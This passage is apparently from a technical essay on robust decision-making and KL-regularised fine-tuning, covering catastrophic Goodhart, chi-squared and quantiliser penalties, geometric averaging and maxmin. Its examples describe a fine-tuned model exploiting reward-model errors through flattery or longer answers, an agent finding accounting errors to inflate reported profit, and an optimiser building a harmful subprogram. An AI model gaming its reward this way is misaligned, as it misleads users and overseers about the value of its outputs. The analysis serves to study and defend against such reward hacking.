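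These experiments are good evidence that an agent with several ways to succeed is harder to defeat, but weaker evidence for the worst-case theorem. The Gaussian example excludes changes like a block in the puck's path, which alters where the puck goes without making its motion noisier. The number of available routes explains the results without reference to an adversary.

### Fine-tuning on a learned reward

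A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then fine-tune the language model to score highly on the learned reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the model they started with.

The only randomness in generating a response comes from the model's own sampling. By the chain rule, the penalties on the individual tokens add up to the KL divergence between two distributions over complete responses. For a given prompt, fine-tuning is therefore a single choice among responses, with the starting model as the reference distribution ν. The learned reward is the estimate U, and the response's true value is V.

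Suppose all responses to a prompt have a true value of 0. One in a thousand contains flattery, and the reward model scores these 10 too high and the rest correctly. At β = 1, the softmax multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(10), or about 22,000, so 96% of the fine-tuned model's responses contain it. At β = 0.5, the share is 13%. The general form of the KL guarantee holds throughout, but at β = 1 the penalised score and the allowance K for the errors are both 3.14, so the guaranteed value is only 0, which the starting model already achieves. The penalty keeps flattery rare as long as β times the overestimate is well below log 1,000, or 6.9.

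### Light and heavy tails

The allowance K is 1/β times the logarithm of the ν-average of exp(β(U − V)), so it depends mainly on how common very large overestimates are. Suppose that under ν the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The softmax raises the average of each by β. At β = 1, the average learned reward rises by 2 and the average true value by 1. The KL divergence is 1, so the penalised score rises by 1. Subtracting K, which is 0.5, leaves a guaranteed gain of 0.5. As β increases, the average true value grows without limit.

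Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for light-tailed errors, whose probability falls off quickly with their size. For these errors, the best policy's true value becomes arbitrarily high as the KL penalty weakens. In the normal example, the error's independence from the true value also matters. If the error instead has variance 5 and a covariance of −2 with the true value, the softmax raises the learned reward by 2β and lowers the true value by β. This would happen if a model wrote longer and longer answers, which the reward model scored higher but users liked less. A stronger KL penalty limits the loss, but any optimisation of this learned reward lowers the true value.

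If the share of responses with an overestimate above t falls like exp(−ct), the average in K is finite only when β is less than c, so the guarantee fails if the penalty is too weak. If the share falls like a power of t, the average is infinite for every positive β, because an exponential grows faster than any power. The true reward is then outside the robust set however strong the penalty is, and even the looser guarantee is vacuous because K is infinite.

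To see how a model could exploit this, suppose that the reward overestimates the true value by more than t for a share t⁻³ of the starting model ν's responses, for every t ≥ 1, and that the error is independent of the true value. The average error is then 1.5. Now suppose that a fine-tuned model produces responses with errors above some t more often than ν does, but keeps the relative probabilities the same within that group and within the rest.

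| Threshold t | Share above t under ν | New share | Rise in learned reward | KL from ν | χ² from ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 150 | 0.220 | 10⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 | 10¹² |

From each row to the next, the learned reward rises tenfold, the KL divergence falls, and the true value stays the same. Even at β = 0.001, an extremely strong penalty, the model in the last row gains 1,500 in learned reward and incurs a penalty of only about 34. No distribution is optimal, because the model can always improve the penalised objective by using a higher threshold. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. They show that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies obtain arbitrarily high learned reward but no more true value than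 the starting model.

Real language models have a maximum response length, so the number of possible responses is finite. The average in K is therefore finite in practice, but it can be so large that the guarantee is useless.

### Penalties that withstand heavier tails

KL divergence does not reflect the problem in the table because it takes the logarithm of the ratio μ(x)/ν(x). Making a group of responses a billion times as likely adds only about 21 to the logarithm, and the penalty multiplies this by the group's new probability, which may be tiny. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, so it rises from row to row.

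The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on the damage. The average error can rise by at most

√(variance of the error under ν × χ²).

In the example, the variance is 0.75, so keeping χ² at or below 1 limits the rise to 0.87. If the objective subtracts λχ² instead, errors can add at most 0.75/(4λ) to the learned reward after subtracting the penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proposed chi-squared regularisation for language models in 2024, the same year that Kwa and colleagues described the heavy-tailed case.

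A quantiliser's bound holds for even heavier tails, since it requires only that the average error be finite. In the example, a rule that makes no response more than 100 times as likely as under ν has an average error of at most 6.96. If the share above t fell like t^(−1.5) instead of t⁻³, the average error would still be finite but the variance would not, so the chi-squared bound would fail while the quantiliser's would still hold. As in the Sudoku example, though, the quantiliser makes little use of excellent but rare responses.

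### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues adapted a method for discrete optimisation to measure the tails of reward models, and the results were consistent with light-tailed error. They had proved that catastrophic Goodhart was possible, but they found no sign of it in the reward models of 2024. They warned that later sources of reward could differ, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications. For instance, an agent rewarded for the profit it reports could find rare accounting errors that raise that figure far more than any honest trade.

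The condition concerns the difference U − V, whose tail can be heavy even if the learned reward U never takes extreme values. This happens when the reward model gives ordinary scores to a few responses that do enormous harm. Measurements of U alone cannot detect these responses. In this case, the KL guarantee does not apply, although the fine-tuned model may still behave acceptably if U does not favour the harmful responses over others.

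Hsu and colleagues' 2026 method adapts its penalty to each prompt's estimated rewards and is more cautious where a few responses have suspiciously high scores. Because it uses only estimated rewards, it cannot protect against harmful responses with ordinary scores.

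## Arguments for and against the worst-case reading

A guarantee against a set of utility functions is useful only if the true function belongs to the set, and mathematics alone cannot show that it does. The equivalence between concave objectives and worst cases still makes it tempting to argue as follows:

1. The decision-maker's objective over distributions is concave and upper-semicontinuous.
2. Every such objective is the worst expected utility over some set of utility functions.
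3. So she is guarding against the functions in that set, or at least she should be.

The premises support only a weaker conclusion, that she chooses as if she were guarding against the set. Take a tax office with one auditor, who visits firm A with probability p and otherwise visits firm B. Both firms know p, and each evades less tax when an audit is more likely: A evades (1 − p)² and B evades p². The office wants to minimise the total, so its objective is

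F(p) = −(1 − p)² − p².

This function is strictly concave and highest at p = ½. The office is certain of every figure, and it randomises because the firms respond to its probabilities. The theorem still supplies a robust set, but the office need not find every function in it plausible. One of them, the tangent at p = 1, assigns −1 to an audit of A and 1 to an audit of B, although the office could score no more than 0 even if nobody evaded any tax.

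The reasoning does work in the other direction. If someone has evidence that the errors in her estimate lie within a certain set, and wants a guarantee against all of them, she can derive the penalty to use. But the evidence has to come from outside the formula. A commenter on *infrafunctions and robust optimization* makes this point about the quantiliser's limit on average error, arguing that the limit hides most of the difficulty. Hard tasks often require building another optimising program, and the new program may not be restrained in the way the first one is.

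Suppose ν spreads the estimated utilities evenly from 0 to 1, and one plan in a thousand, rated near 1, builds a program that does 1,000 units of harm. That plan alone adds about 1 to the average error, which is large enough that the best choice is to keep ν. A designer who assumed an average error of 0.005 would instead sample from the top 10% of plans. The agent would then pick the harmful plan 1% of the time, causing about 10 units of harm on average. The commenter suggests drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and allowing for much worse utilities beyond them, but admits that such an agent would have a reason to stop people from bringing about unfamiliar outcomes.

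Another commenter began to infer that every quantiliser would leave its own program alone, since every quantiliser acts as if it believed the limit on errors. The commenter then thought of a counterexample, a reference distribution that always rewrites the agent into something else, so acting as if the limit holds does not guarantee that it does.

### Other readings of the KL formula

Before Pedro Ortega worked out the adversarial reading with Daniel Lee, he and Daniel Braun proposed a different one in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013). In that reading, ν is what an agent would do without deliberating, μ is what it does after deliberating, and 1/β is the utility deducted for each unit of KL divergence between them. The estimated utilities can be perfectly accurate. In the running example at β = 1, the agent chooses B 24.5% of the time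 because always choosing A would add more to the deduction than to the expected utility. If computation takes fewer resources, β rises and the agent chooses A more often.

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) applies a similar cost to learning. A person does not know the state s, which determines what the options are worth, and pays λ for each unit of information about it. Her best strategy is to choose option x in state s with a probability proportional to

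P(x) exp(u(x, s)/λ),

where P(x) is how often she chooses x across all states. P takes the place of ν, but it is part of the solution instead of being fixed in advance.

For example, suppose that either A or B is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and λ = 1. If A and B are equally likely to be the good option, she chooses the good one 73% of the time. If A is good with probability 0.7, she chooses A in 97% of the cases where it is good and in 84% of those where it is not. If that probability exceeds 0.731, she learns nothing and always chooses A. Her initial beliefs would have no such effect if ν were fixed, so an experimenter could test for the effect by varying them. Her choices look random to others because what she learns is imprecise, not because she tosses a coin. If somebody told her the state, she would always choose the better option.

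Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* for a Bayesian reading of the penalty used in fine-tuning language models. The reference distribution is the prior, exp(βU(x)) is the strength of the evidence in favour of text x, and the softmax is the posterior. The penalised objective falls short of its maximum by 1/β times the policy's KL divergence from the softmax, so fine-tuning approximates the posterior. On this account the penalty is part of the target, because without it the best policy would collapse onto the texts with the highest reward.

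The Bayesian and worst-case readings treat a second opinion differently. Suppose a second reviewer also rates A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. A Bayesian who treats the two ratings as independent evidence multiplies their effects, which raises the probability of A from 0.665 to 0.867. On the worst-case reading, someone worried about errors should ask whether the reviewers could share a mistake. If they could, their agreement may be weak evidence against large overestimates, and she has less reason to raise β.

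The Bayesian reading also leaves someone who has to make a single decision without a reason to sample from the posterior, though a posterior suits a language model that should produce varied text. If exactly one option is right and the posterior gives A a probability of 0.665, choosing A is right 66.5% of the time, while sampling is right only 51% of the time.

| Reading | What ν is | What would make the choice less random |
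|---|---|---|
| Cost of deliberating | Behaviour before deliberation | More time or cheaper computation |
| Cost of learning | Average behaviour across states | Cheaper information or a more lopsided prior |
| Bayesian updating | A prior | More independent evidence |
| Worst case | The distribution used to limit the errors | Evidence that large overestimates are rare |

The same choice frequencies are compatible with all four readings, just as they were with the different adversaries of the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. The guarantee also holds whatever the motive, so someone who accepts the penalty to save effort gets the same protection against the functions in the robust set as someone who fears them.

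### Concavity as a capacity for compromise

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) brings together methods that maximise a geometric average, including Nash bargaining and Kelly betting. In a comment on Diffractor's post, Garrabrant describes a concave objective as a capacity for compromise. If someone gets at least half the benefit from a 50% chance of getting her way, she can settle a dispute by lot.

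He links the two readings to two definitions of a convex set. In the first, the region under a concave curve contains the straight line between any two of its points, which is the property that matters for merging preferences. In the second, the region is the overlap of the regions below the curve's tangents, and each tangent is a utility function the adversary could pick.

Let U₁, …, Uₙ be utility functions that are never negative, with weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. Their geometric average is

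G(μ) = μ(U₁)^w₁ × … × μ(Uₙ)^wₙ.

With equal weights, maximising G means maximising the product of the expected utilities. This is Nash's bargaining solution if each person's utility is zero when bargaining fails. *The Geometric Expectation* describes this solution as geometric maximisation by someone who does not know which of the people she is.

Suppose A is worth 1 to Carol and 0 to Dan, while B is worth 0 to Carol and 0.6 to Dan. The table gives the best probability of choosing A under three rules, before and after rescaling Dan's utility.

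| Rule | Probability of A | After multiplying Dan's utilities by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 0 |
| Geometric average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.375 | 0.857 |

Geometric averaging needs a zero point for each person's utilities but no common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by a constant multiplies every distribution's score by the same factor. If Dan's utilities for both options rise by 1, however, the best probability of A goes from 0.5 to 1, because he now has little to lose relative to what he has.

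Garrabrant values the method's resistance to "utility monsters", people whose utilities are so large that they outweigh everyone else's. Suppose the nth person has weight 2⁻ⁿ and gets utility 4ⁿ from one option and nothing from the other. Odd-numbered people favour A and even-numbered people favour B. The running total of A's advantage is 2, −2, 6, −10 and so on, so the ordinary average does not converge. In the geometric average, the factors 4ⁿ do not affect the choice. The odd-numbered people have two thirds of the weight, so the best distribution gives A a probability of 2/3.

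Diffractor proves that the geometric average of utility functions is an infrafunction, as part of a family of averages that runs from the ordinary average to the minimum. For two people with equal weights, the proof is short. Let one lottery give them expected utilities a and b, and another c and d. An even mixture scores at least the average of the two lotteries' scores if

√((a + c)(b + d)) ≥ √(ab) + √(cd).

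Squaring both sides reduces this to ad + bc ≥ 2√(abcd), which holds because (√(ad) − √(bc))² cannot be negative.

Diffractor did not know which utility functions the adversary would be choosing from. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric averages gives an answer. For any positive numbers λ₁, …, λₙ whose weighted geometric average is 1,

Σ wᵢ λᵢ μ(Uᵢ) ≥ G(μ).

If every expected utility is positive, the two sides are equal when λᵢ is proportional to 1/μ(Uᵢ). The adversary therefore rescales people's utility functions, and can make one person's count for less only by making someone else's count for more. With two people who value A and B at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the adversary can choose any pair with V(A)V(B) = ¼, which gives the half-circle from earlier. The worst case is therefore taken over exchange rates between people's utilities. Someone unsure of the right rate may find this a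 good reason to use the geometric average, but two people who only want to be fair can use it even if they have no doubt about the rate.

### Fairness and the independence axiom

This kind of fairness conflicts with the independence axiom, which Garrabrant rejects. According to *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, people dismiss Nash bargaining because it often recommends randomising, which no utility function can strictly prefer. Garrabrant sees this as a flaw in utility functions rather than in Nash bargaining.

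*Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* gives the example of a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and if those were the only options they would pick Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, and they would certainly move there if he got it. Because the move to California would already satisfy Bob's wishes so well, they plan on Atlanta if the offer falls through.

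Suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 1.5, 1 and 1 to Alice, and 1, 3 and 10 to Bob. The product of their values is higher for Boston (3) than for Atlanta (1.5). Once the 80% chance of California is included, Atlanta has the higher product. Planning on Atlanta gives Alice 1.1 and Bob 8.2, for a product of 9.02, while planning on Boston gives them 1 and 8.6, for a product of 8.6.

Someone might try to exploit the couple by offering, once the job has fallen through, to move them to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse because they still want to follow their original plan. One can also try to restore expected utility by counting "Atlanta after a failed application" as a separate outcome. That would work for a single probability of an offer, but with these numbers the couple prefer Boston whenever the chance is below one third, so their utility function would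 have to depend on the probability as well as on what happened.

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if a group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Anyone who wants the couple to satisfy the independence axiom must therefore give up the geometric average. Whether that is a loss depends on whether a fair chance has value in itself, which we cannot settle with mathematics.

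### The Game of Drawers

So8res argues in the LessWrong post *Knightian uncertainty* that maxmin expected utility does not even produce caution. In the post's example, a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 | Gain $10 |

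Drawer A is worth $3 on average in Box 1 and $5 in Box 2. If only the box is ambiguous and the player values money in proportion to its amount, maxmin picks drawer A, because its worst average is $3 and the other drawer's is $2. She then has a 99% chance of losing $1,000. So8res concludes that a player following the rule is defensive about one kind of uncertainty and gambles freely with the rest.

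The gamble looks reckless because the prizes are in dollars. A player with $10,000 and logarithmic utility loses about 0.08 in expected utility by opening drawer A in either box, so maxmin picks drawer B. So8res likewise defends expected utility by arguing that caution belongs in the conversion from money to utility, but a maxmin player can make that conversion too. If the prizes are already measured in utility, drawer A is no longer reckless, and an expected-utility maximiser would also choose it if she gave Box 1 a probability above 5/6.

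The game does reveal a different fault in maxmin, which chooses drawer A however unlikely Box 1 is, as long as the player cannot rule out Box 1 or put a lower limit on the chance of Box 2. Yet A is better by 1 in Box 1, while drawer B is better by 5 in Box 2. So8res adds that expected-utility maximisers are also cautious when they face an adversary, but maxmin players stay defensive even without one. Evidence can shrink a maxmin player's set of probabilities, but this raises the updating problems described in the earlier section.

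### Where to draw the set

So8res also considers a tennis match that is already over, in which one player was far better than the other. A bettor knows that the probability that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1, but not which. Under maxmin over those two values, she would reject a bet on either player even at odds of a billion to one. Raiffa's coin answers this objection to maxmin if she can choose the player, because tossing a coin to pick one gives her an even chance of winning whoever won the match, so she should take the bet. The objection still applies if she can bet only on Anabel.

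In that case, the problem is deciding what to include in the set. Taking the worst case over every conceivable possibility would be useless, since there is always some chance that reality is far worse than it seems. A maxmin decision-maker must therefore exclude some possibilities, and a small change in what she excludes can have a large effect. Suppose she starts with the estimate of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, then adds a single function under which A is worth −10 and the others are unchanged. Her best choice changes from A for certain to B for certain, however implausible the added function is. An expected-utility maximiser would switch only if she gave that function a probability above 1/12.

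A commenter on Diffractor's post asked whether one could consider the worst 10% of possibilities instead of the single worst. This is possible given a probability distribution over utility functions. The average over the worst 10% is also a worst case, because it equals the lowest expected value an adversary could produce by making any function up to ten times as likely. If the function that values A at −10 has a probability of 0.001, the adversary can raise it to 0.01, and A is still worth 1.88. The rule still guards against unlikely errors without letting every one of them rule out an option, but it needs the probabilities that maxmin was meant to avoid.

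### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein extended the case against ambiguity aversion in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009). They argued that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding free information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. They also denied that sets of distributions are beliefs in the usual sense, because the theories that use them lack a useful account of updating. They attributed Ellsberg's choices to a learned distrust of bets whose odds somebody could manipulate, which people wrongly carry into experiments.

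Several replies appeared the same year. Marciano Siniscalchi argued that the seemingly absurd behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Sujoy Mukerji replied that many of the arguments do not apply to newer models. Klaus Nehring agreed that the literature had not shown that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but thought that a rational person should respond to ambiguity by looking for robust choices rather than avoiding ambiguity itself.

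The experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues gives some support to the habit explanation. Even after watching both videos, some students preferred the 49% bet to the coin, although nobody could have rigged the box in response to the toss.

The decision-maker has a better reason to be suspicious of errors in utilities, because choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options she has overestimated. If 100 options are all worth 0 and her estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, even if nobody is working against her. But an expected-utility maximiser who knows this can adjust her estimates downwards and then choose the option with the highest adjusted estimate, without randomising. Selection errors are therefore a reason for caution, but they are a reason to randomise only if she cannot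 say how large a correction each option needs.

### Smooth ambiguity

*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) avoids the jump from ignoring a possibility to letting it decide everything. The decision-maker gives each probability model pᵢ a weight wᵢ and ranks acts by

Σ wᵢ φ(E_pᵢ(f)),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is expected utility. If φ is concave, she dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from model to model. The weights describe the ambiguity she perceives and φ describes her attitude to it, whereas the set in maxmin has to do both jobs.

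With φ(x) = −exp(−αx), the rule approaches maxmin over the models with positive weight as α grows. For example, a bet whose chance of winning is either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal weights, is worth 0.480 at α = 1, 0.367 at α = 10 and 0.307 at α = 100, compared with a maxmin value of 0.3. In the Game of Drawers, a player who gives the two boxes equal weight and values money in proportion to its amount chooses drawer B unless α is above about 0.35 per dollar.

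The same formula works with utility functions in place of probability models, and geometric averaging is then the case where φ is the logarithm. Suppose one utility function, with weight 0.6, assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, and another, with weight 0.4, assigns 0 to A and 1 to B.

| Rule | Best probability of A |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 |
| Smooth, exponential with α = 1 | 0.703 |
| Geometric average | 0.6 |
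| Smooth, exponential with α = 10 | 0.520 |
| Maxmin | 0.5 |

All of these objectives are concave in the distribution over options, so each has an adversarial representation. But a person who uses the smooth rule can weight each utility function by how plausible she finds it, and does not have to believe that the worst one is true. This makes the smooth rule easier to defend for a designer who has such weights. The rule still requires a choice of φ, and a designer with no basis for the weights still faces the problem that led to maxmin.

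### Relying on a coin

One commenter on Diffractor's post was uneasy about making randomness essential and would have preferred another way to restrain an optimiser. The unease is reasonable, because a guarantee about a mixture applies only to the average outcome. In the example with an average error of ½, an even mixture of A and B guarantees an average of 0.75. If all the error falls on A, half of the draws give 0.5 and half give 1. Someone who cannot tolerate the bad draw should exclude the option that produces it beforehand instead of making it less likely.

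If the decision-maker can divide her resources between the options, she may be able to hedge without randomising, as Kelly's gambler does. If the options are indivisible, choosing one for certain may guarantee less than randomising between them. In this example the best single option, A, guarantees only 0.5. She could get the higher guarantee without true chance by choosing A or B according to whether the last digit of a serial number is odd or even, provided that both are equally likely and the digit is independent of the errors in her estimate.
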